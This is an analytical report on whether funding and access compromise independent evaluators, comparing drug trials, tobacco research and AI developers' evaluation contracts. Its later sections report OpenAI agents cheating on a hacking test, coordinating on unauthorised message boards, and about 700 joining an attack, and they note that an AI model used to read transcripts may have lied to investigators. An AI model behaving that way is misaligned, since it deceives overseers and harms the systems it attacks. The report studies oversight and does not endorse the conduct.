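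The pilot's main outcome would be the rate of false reassurance, which is how often an evaluator clears a test area in which a blind recheck finds a serious problem. If this rate were 29% for evaluators chosen by developers and 5% for assigned ones, as in Gujarat, the pilot would need about 35 test areas in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If assignment achieved only half that improvement, bringing the rate down to 17%, it would need about 190 in each. Five developers each releasing four models a year, with four test areas per model, would provide 80 test areas a year. At that pace, the pilot could detect a Gujarat-sized effect within a year, but the smaller effect would take nearly five. Results from the same developer will tend to resemble one another, which would increase the number of test areas needed.

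A pilot should also count false alarms, because an assigned evaluator with no client to please might exaggerate problems. It should record what each developer did about the problems found, because Gujarat's honest audits would not have been worth paying for if pollution hadn't fallen. Finally, it should time how long assigned and chosen evaluators wait for accounts, documents and answers. A developer that can't pick its evaluator can still slow the work, and anyone comparing only the verdicts might mistake the resulting thin report for a lenient one.

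## Whether sponsors shape research and criticism: evidence from science and advocacy

The law sets the questions a pollution auditor answers, but researchers and campaigners choose most of their own, so a sponsor might influence them without asking for a particular answer. If this happens often, banning contingent payment and promising recipients editorial control would miss much of the problem. Medicine has the best evidence on this, because manufacturers pay for many trials of their own drugs and most trial reports declare who paid.

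### Drug trials

The standard work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an international network that sums up medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and his colleagues pooled 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

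Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, these ratios would imply about 76 favourable results and 80 favourable conclusions in every 100 sponsored studies. Only four papers had usable data on side effects, and the estimate was too uncertain to mean much. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, spoke of "definitive evidence" of bias, but Cochrane itself graded the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

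Lundh and colleagues tested whether sloppier methods could explain the sponsored trials' results, and found that these trials did no worse than others on the usual measures of quality, such as whether patients were really assigned to treatments at random, how many dropped out, and whether the researchers reported only some of their outcomes. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. These measures assess how well a trial answers its question, but not whether the question was fair.

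Sponsored trials could also succeed more often without any bias, if companies pay for large trials only when they already expect their drugs to work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Expecting a drug to work doesn't justify that mismatch, so this can't be the full explanation.

Checklists for AI evaluators, such as AEF-1, have the same limits as the checks on trials. Readers can use them to confirm that an evaluator had enough access and disclosed its interests, but not to judge whether it studied the right thing.

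### Questions, comparisons and unpublished results

Sponsors can steer medical research by deciding what to pay for, just as developers can steer the evaluators they hire. A company that makes a blood pressure drug has good reason to fund a trial of the drug against a placebo, but little reason to fund one against exercise. Even if every trial it funds is run honestly, after twenty years doctors will know a great deal about the drug and not much about exercise, and nobody could find that bias by inspecting any one trial.

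A sponsor can also choose a weak comparison, for instance by testing a full dose of its own drug against a low dose of a rival's. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials comparing statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. About half the articles favoured the drug under test and 15% favoured the comparator. Industry funded at least 95 of the trials, but only 20 of those articles disclosed the sponsor's role. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed the data or helped to write the article. Similarly, an AI developer can truthfully announce that a new model is safer than its last one, even if the last one was unusually unsafe.

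The third way sponsors can shape research is by withholding results. If a company runs 20 trials of a drug that does nothing, one will probably look like a success by chance, and the company can publish only that one without falsifying anything. A register of planned trials makes selective publication harder, and the register of AI evaluations suggested earlier would do the same.

Sponsors sometimes want accurate results more than favourable ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies and found that the drugs looked more effective in those without industry funding. A plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions on human trials wants to know if the drug works. The industry-funded studies still tended to have more favourable conclusions (18 of 19, against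 21 of 28), although that difference could be chance. Similarly, a developer that buys a private test to find bugs probably wants the truth, but its interest is different if it will quote the result in a press release.

### The tobacco industry's research councils

Cigarette makers used all of these channels at once. Their chief executives set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, shortly after research linked smoking to lung cancer. According to Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill persuaded the chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the industry produced a scientific controversy by deliberately creating conflicts of interest among academics.

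The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, looked respectable because several rival companies paid into it and it had an advisory board of well-regarded scientists. But Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* shows from internal company documents that the board didn't review everything. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council gave at least $14.6 million to "special projects", which lawyers helped to select, design and publicise. Law firms also paid for research directly, including work on whether genes, stress or low-protein diets might contribute to disease. These are legitimate scientific questions, and the industry wanted them studied because any answer would draw attention away from cigarettes.

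A later organisation, the Center for Indoor Air Research, had the same split. From 1989 to 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects that its scientific advisers had reviewed and $4.0 million to projects that tobacco executives had reviewed. About 70% of the adviser-reviewed projects concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two thirds of the executive-reviewed projects concerned second-hand smoke. The executives needed to control only about a quarter of the money, because the rest of the programme made the centre look independent.

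The tobacco companies' experience is a problem for proposals to pool AI developers' money. The companies had a common fund, a scientific board and peer review, but they still got the research they wanted because they could also fund projects without the board's approval. An AI fund would need a rule that its committee must approve every grant, even for urgent work.

The tobacco industry also hid results. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and company executives decided which of its findings to publish. They withheld studies suggesting that the smoke from a burning cigarette's tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

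The best measurement of how sponsors affect scientific opinion comes from review articles, which sum up other people's studies. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Ten of the 75 reviews by other authors reached the same conclusion.

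Of the 31 authors with industry ties, 29 (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of the 75 others (13%). The odds of finding no harm were therefore about 94 times as high for authors with ties. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds were 88 times as high, and none of those other factors made a detectable difference. The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have looked for scientists who already agreed with it. Which of these happened makes little difference to someone reading a single review.

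Sponsorship had a far larger effect in tobacco research than in drug trials, with a ratio of probabilities of about seven compared with 1.34. Cigarette makers could accept only one answer, whereas a drug company has some interest in learning that a drug fails, and regulators examine its trials. AI developers are probably closer to drug companies, since many of their staff want to know what is wrong with the models, but they don't yet face anything like a drug regulator.

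### Why WHO refused

In 1998 a settlement between American states and the tobacco companies dissolved both research bodies. A court later barred the companies from rebuilding them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. In September 2017 Philip Morris International announced that it would give a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation promised that its funder could not influence how it spent the money, a claim that UCSF (2017) compared to claims made by earlier industry front groups.

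The World Health Organization (WHO, 2017) refused to work with the foundation and told governments to refuse as well, citing a treaty that requires them to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. It also objected that Philip Morris still opposed policies known to reduce smoking and had recently spent about $24 million fighting Uruguay over health warnings on packets. It added that the industry had sold "light" cigarettes as less harmful when it knew they weren't. WHO accepted that research on less harmful products was needed but said tobacco companies shouldn't fund it. The foundation's head replied that his work was independent (Medical Dialogues, *WHO tells governments to reject Philip Morris-funded smoking foundation*).

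WHO argued that no contract the foundation signed, however well written, could make up for the company's record. That was harsh on any honest researcher who took the money, but reasonable given what the documents had revealed. By the same test, an AI developer that asks for mandatory audits and supports the bills that would create them would fare better than one that asks for audits in essays but lobbies against the bills.

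### The Health Effects Institute

Industry money can support credible research. The Health Effects Institute, a U.S. nonprofit, has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980 with money from the Environmental Protection Agency and from car and engine makers. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its government and industry funding as typically balanced.

The Health Effects Institute separates people who want a result from people who produce one. Its research committee invites proposals, picks the studies and oversees them. A separate review committee examines the finished reports and publishes its own commentary. Both committees are independent of the sponsors and of each other, according to the institute's *About HEI*. Sponsors do have a say in the agenda. The institute consults the EPA, its corporate sponsors and others on what research is needed, according to an EPA grant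 description on HigherGov. In 2025, nearly all the committee members were university professors.

The Health Effects Institute's best-known work is its reanalysis of Harvard's Six Cities study, which had found that people died sooner in more polluted American cities. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on that study to set limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress questioned the data, which the Harvard researchers couldn't simply publish because they had promised participants privacy. The institute gave an outside team access to it, and in 2000 the team confirmed the original findings, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The Harvard researchers had put the death rate in the dirtiest city 26% above that in the cleanest, and the new team put it at 28%.

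Half of the institute's regular funding came from companies that would have benefited from the opposite result, so this is good evidence that the structure works. But the EPA wanted its limits upheld, so one of the two main sponsors would have been pleased with either result. A case in which both sponsors wanted the same answer would be a better test. Some of the institute's later findings must have been unwelcome to its backers. In 2010 it reported strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse. In 2025 the institute, whose supporters include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, published a study in which oil and gas activity was the dominant source of air pollution around sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado.

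Evidence from clinical trials gives some support to joint funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded by industry alone, and in 80% of 106 trials funded by industry together with others. The jointly funded trials may have been designed to answer different questions, so this is only suggestive.

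The institute's balanced funding may now be at risk. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it was closing its Office of Research and Development, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported. The institute's sponsor page lists that office first among its EPA sponsors. The agency still appears as a sponsor in the 2025 annual report, but it is unclear how much it pays. The report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers, while the page, which seems to be older, lists 24. If the EPA left, the committees would stay the same, but the car makers would become the main funders, and no opposing funder could object if they wanted to cut the budget after a report they disliked.

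An AI version would need a sponsor that wants developers' problems found. Rival developers would be poor sponsors, because OpenAI might welcome a bad report on Google but neither would welcome one that led to strict regulation of both. Insurers or large business customers would be better, and so would a government that wasn't keen to promote its own AI companies.

### Technology companies and their critics

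Bak-Coleman points to WHO's refusal and the Cochrane review when he asks whether AI evaluators can be independent of their donors. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made a fuller comparison between technology and tobacco in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. The same was true of those who worked on AI ethics. They argued that the companies, like cigarette makers, use grants to look responsible, to influence universities' decisions and to find sympathetic academics.

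The comparison with tobacco is open to good objections. Cigarettes kill people when used as intended, and AI models mostly don't. Companies have ordinary reasons to fund computer science, since they hire its graduates and use its results. The four rich universities in the study may not be typical. Most importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla counted grants but did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded scholars, whereas Barnes and Bero made that comparison for passive smoking. Plenty of academics with technology grants criticise technology companies. The study shows that the opportunity for influence is common, but it doesn't measure how much influence there is.

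The comparison between AI developers and the tobacco industry is fairer if it is about method. The tobacco industry paid for sound research on the wrong questions, and an AI developer could do something similar without bad intent. If companies pay for ethics research on making models fairer, and nobody pays for research on whether to build some models at all, the literature will lean toward the first question even if every paper in it is correct.

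A dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, shows how money might affect criticism. Barry Lynn ran its Open Markets team, which campaigned against monopolies. In June 2017 he praised the European Union for fining Google €2.4 billion and called on American regulators to act too. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired its board. Within days of Lynn's statement, New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told him his team had to leave.

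Lynn said that New America expelled his team because Google was unhappy. Slaughter denied this, saying that the content of the team's work had nothing to do with it and that Lynn had repeatedly failed to be open and collegial. Google also denied playing any part. However, Slaughter had earlier written to Lynn urging him to think about how he was endangering funding for others.

Both accounts could be largely true. Slaughter was responsible for many other programmes, some of which relied on Google's money, and almost anyone in her position would think it uncollegial of someone to put that money at risk without warning. Google wouldn't have needed to ask for anything. Lynn's team of about ten became the Open Markets Institute and went on criticising Google. It is harder to know what other think tanks funded by Google decided not to write after reading about the case.

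### Meta's trust for its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to fund a critic it couldn't punish. Its Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. An irrevocable trust pays the board's members and staff. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It must follow the board's rulings on particular posts but may reject its wider recommendations.

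The board has been willing to criticise Meta. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment, and a year later it concluded that this system seemed designed mainly to satisfy business concerns. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for hastily announcing looser content rules. It has also overturned Meta's decision in most of its cases, but this proves little because it tends to pick cases where Meta may well have been wrong.

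The trust protects the board's income, but Meta limited the board's scope by designing it to judge content. The board can't order changes to the advertising business or to the system that decides which posts people see, which are the subject of some of the harshest criticism of Meta. The money will also run out eventually, as the second payment shows, and Meta will then decide whether to make a third.

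| Body | Who paid | Who chose the work | How a sponsor could still influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Tobacco companies | A scientific board, and lawyers for special projects | Through the lawyers' projects |
| Center for Indoor Air Research | Tobacco companies | Scientific advisers, and company executives for some projects | Through the executives' projects |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers | A committee independent of sponsors | By consultation on the agenda, or by leaving |
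| Open Markets at New America | Many donors, including Google | The team itself | Through its host's other programmes |
| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | The board, within limits Meta set | By setting the scope and renewing the money |

### Would research safeguards protect a watchdog?

The Health Effects Institute's safeguards suit research on a fixed question, but a watchdog chooses its own targets. Requiring a committee to approve each target in advance would slow the watchdog down and probably make its work dull.

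Balanced funding also works less well for watchdogs than for research institutes. An institute with two opposing sponsors can publish what it finds and disappoint one of them, but a watchdog would have two organisations it would prefer not to attack. There is a little evidence that advertisers have this effect on news outlets. Kennedy and Bero (1999) studied how newspapers and magazines covered research on passive smoking from 1981 to 1994, and found that magazines that accepted tobacco advertising were more likely to describe the research as controversial. Tobacco companies may have chosen magazines whose editors already took that view, but the pattern did not require a contract about coverage.

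An endowment is more promising. A watchdog that spends $5 million a year and draws 4% annually from its investments needs $125 million to last indefinitely. A trust that spent all its money over ten years would need only about $50 million. A large developer could afford either, and after a single irrevocable gift with no limits on scope, it would have no payment left to withhold. The staff might still feel grateful, and critics could still say of the watchdog what WHO said of the smoke-free foundation. The endowment would also have to avoid AI shares, for the same reason that donors who hold them are a worry.

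Some watchdog work is close enough to research for the institute's methods to fit. The Future of Life Institute's index grades every developer on the same list of indicators, so outsiders can see the criteria and check whether they were applied evenly. A developer-backed fund could pay for a scorecard like that if an independent committee set the criteria and the group published every grade. Paying for investigative journalism or a campaign against a particular product would be much riskier. Until someone has tested these arrangements, watchdogs that can operate without developers' money should probably refuse it.

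### Testing whether money quiets a watchdog

It is hard to measure the criticism a watchdog doesn't make. A researcher could ask people who don't know who funds whom to list events that any AI watchdog might have criticised, such as security breaches, broken safety promises and delayed system cards. The researcher would then record which watchdogs criticised the developer within a month of each event, and how severely.

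Suppose watchdogs that take no money from a developer criticise 60% of that developer's listed events, and watchdogs it funds criticise 45%. A study would need about 170 observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with each observation recording whether one watchdog criticised one event. Ten watchdogs of each kind and 17 events would provide that many. In practice the study would need more, because the same watchdog's decisions about different events will tend to be similar.

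Developers will tend to give money to friendly groups, so simply comparing funded and unfunded groups would exaggerate the effect of the money. Researchers would do better to follow the same groups before and after a grant starts or ends, as Jiang and colleagues did with Standard & Poor's. The best design would use a lottery. If a developer's fund had more acceptable applicants than money, it could draw lots among them, and researchers could compare what the winners and losers went on to write. They should also check whether winners became harsher on the donor's rivals.

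Statistics alone may miss the kind of influence that New America's staff argued about. Historians understand the tobacco industry's methods so well only because lawsuits made millions of its internal documents public, and Bero notes that this insight is not available for most industries. Epoch AI's trouble over FrontierMath began with a contract that it couldn't disclose. A developer that funds a watchdog could agree at the outset to publish the grant agreement and, after a few years, all its correspondence with the group.

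## Whether access gives developers more leverage than money

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still has to ask the developer for access. Bond ratings and factory audits offer little guidance here, because a rating agency can read a company's public accounts without permission and anyone can see smoke coming out of a chimney. Only the developer has its unreleased models, training data and internal messages, so it can decide which of these an evaluator sees, for how long, and what the evaluator may publish afterwards.

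### What assessors sign

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 let an assessor publish research from its work on three conditions. The publication can't be commercial, it can't disclose confidential information without OpenAI's prior written agreement, and the assessor must submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date, and whatever the assessor discovers by using that model, including anything alarming.

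The definition becomes less restrictive once the model is public, which helps an evaluator who can wait but not one who wants to warn people before the release. Developers may also never release the snapshots they save partway through training. In one excerpt, most of the confidentiality duties end after two years, except those for trade secrets, but the model will probably be obsolete by then.

None of these terms depends on payment. OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications from outside assessments to protect confidential information and check facts. An assessor that declines the fee apparently gets the same review. OpenAI has approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on an earlier model, o1, but outsiders can't see which reports it turned down, if any.

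The embedded evaluations of autumn 2026 reopened the argument. Dario Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control. One of them said the companies had also discussed having employees watch the embedded teams work. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position, at least towards some evaluators. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

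Developers have good reason to worry about sharing trade secrets, because an evaluator who learns how Anthropic trains its models could be working at OpenAI next month. But those secrets are often the facts an evaluator most needs, such as how a model learned to misbehave. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access comes at a cost.

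### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows how this works when nobody pays the investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions about what the agents had done between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was sensible, but it was also the one whose answer was most likely to help OpenAI. The answer was largely yes, because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to hack in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

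The agreement excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but May was outside the agreed dates. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, filled part of this gap. MINT Research notes that it described increasingly complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and acknowledged that training had then reinforced the cheating. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting this, but the public had only the company's word for what may be the most important fact about the incident.

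Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On that visit and another in early August, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule, bringing the total to about 1,300. They substantially expanded and revised their report after each return. If they had stopped after two days, they would have seen just over a fifth of the transcripts, all chosen by the company they were investigating.

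They also checked whether they had been given everything by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. Other evaluators could copy this check wherever a developer keeps two separate records of the same events. But it couldn't replace direct access. The investigators had to ask OpenAI for each dataset, and they couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, a model OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

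OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, although the confidential version contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. They also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after hearing OpenAI's comments. Changes of emphasis are more worrying than corrections of fact, because most readers remember mainly what a report stresses.

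In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Because it comes from the evaluators themselves, this is the most direct evidence available that access can influence an evaluator who has refused payment. Rules about fees, shares or gifts would not detect that influence. Their motive was partly public-spirited, because they wanted outside investigations to continue, whoever carried them out.

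The investigators did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their own estimate, or more than $20,000 per investigator per day. METR could have paid for this out of its $71 million, but the unusually high usage limits that OpenAI granted would have been harder to replace. Without them, three people could not have read so much material in time. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats the reliance on AI as a serious weakness. The investigators agree, but say they could not have finished in time without it.

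The report still embarrassed OpenAI by showing that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Access seems to have influenced the report's scope and tone more than its central findings.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The embedded evaluations were supposed to give outsiders something closer to an employee's view. The terms vary a great deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
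|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's, except customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | Selected models and snapshots, training data, monitoring systems | One large training run, with its snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Duration | Unknown | Four months | Unknown | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in early 2027 | Unknown |
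| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Unknown | Approved researchers | Unknown, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
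| Veto | None | None over unfavourable findings; employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | None announced | Over public results about internal-only models | None announced |
| Pay | None | Unknown; Apollo normally charges | None | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Unknown |

The details about Anthropic come from Clubic's account of its October announcement. Mowshowitz quotes most of OpenAI's and Apollo's terms from their own announcements.

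METR takes no money from either company but has much better access at one, so refusing money doesn't determine what an evaluator gets to see. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, the evaluator investigates specific questions with whatever access Anthropic grants and publishes only with Anthropic's consent. At the second, it sees more and publishes freely, subject to redactions. The third adds access close to an employee's, which only METR has so far. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level and may move up afterwards.

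A company can reasonably trust an evaluator with more access once it has seen that the evaluator can keep secrets. But a newcomer at the lowest access level knows that the company reading its first report will also decide whether to promote it. New evaluators therefore have a stronger reason than METR to be polite, and they are also the ones outsiders know least about.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than anyone outside. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't make its examiners leave, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably ask it to go.

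### Was it "employee-like" access?

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but many researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could see Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, called METR's assignment extremely narrow. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one it would carry out.

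Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI has a procedure for confirming things that assessors learn informally. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

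OpenAI's reply defends the programme well as a pilot, but it doesn't defend the promise. An employee doesn't need the company's permission for each conversation with a colleague, and Anthropic had offered access closer to an employee's a month earlier. Mowshowitz's more important criticism is that none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo, METR and Transluce will examine models and tests, but not the company's conduct, which an auditor would normally check first.

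Mother Jones objects that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. This seems less serious, since a group studying a training run needs different access from one reviewing tests. But differing terms do make it hard to tell whether an assessor got less access because it needed less or because it negotiated badly. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as its article discloses.

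### The October dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says a manager told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He also says that "talking to METR was my job". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. All three believe OpenAI dismissed them for their views on safety or for working with outsiders.

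OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI described misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' public letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

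Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if, for example, OpenAI had a procedure for clearing material before it went to METR and the researchers thought their jobs already allowed them to share it. But an OpenAI employee deciding whether to mention something odd to Apollo will remember that the company dismissed METR's main contact there. The researchers also warned that their former colleagues were already afraid to speak. Evaluators would be better protected if OpenAI gave staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators and promised not to punish anyone who stayed within it.

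### METR's report on Anthropic's research speed

Dependence on access doesn't seem to have stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the closest access it has given any outside evaluator, so the harsh review evidently didn't lead Anthropic to cut METR off.

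The larger test came on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

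The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered casually and a company doesn't speed up as much as an individual does.

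Some of this was certainly inconvenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Speaking for herself, Cotra went further. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

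It's less clear that the main finding was unwelcome. Investors might welcome the news that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed, and a company that wants everyone to slow down can cite the finding as a reason. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The criticism of the August report is therefore better evidence of METR's independence than the main finding is.

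Anthropic also decided what readers could check, redacting most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, explaining that the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a good reason, but a company with something to hide would also give it. METR's redaction statement, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table listing which key evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

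METR usually discloses its donations, its refusal of payment, and the access and free tokens it receives from the companies it evaluates. In this assessment, METR probably had more at stake in access than in money. Anthropic announced that METR would become an embedded evaluator on 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended. McCandlish described the two projects as separate, but METR was presumably negotiating the best access in the industry while it was still assessing Anthropic. Readers can't tell from the disclosure about money whether this affected the assessment.

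METR is also unusually hard to punish. Anthropic would look much worse if it threw out the field's best-known evaluator after an unflattering report than if it quietly declined to renew a small group at the lowest level. METR's record therefore shows that an evaluator with a strong reputation and its own money can publish unwelcome findings, but it is weak evidence about evaluators that lack both.

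### Access as a legal right

The obvious remedy is to take the decision about access away from developers, and Europe has begun to do so. MINT Research reports that companies signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. The duty applies only to signatories, and "adequate" is open to interpretation. The yearly compliance audits that Illinois will require can hardly work unless auditors see internal records, but developers will still hire the auditors. Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that such rules require security and privacy with little guidance on how to achieve them, and that lawmakers should be ambitious in requiring deep, secure access.

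Recent events support her. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation left out whether the incident was part of a pattern. ITPro reports that in November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and claimed that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim. But unlike METR, a public official doesn't have to agree with OpenAI on which questions to ask.

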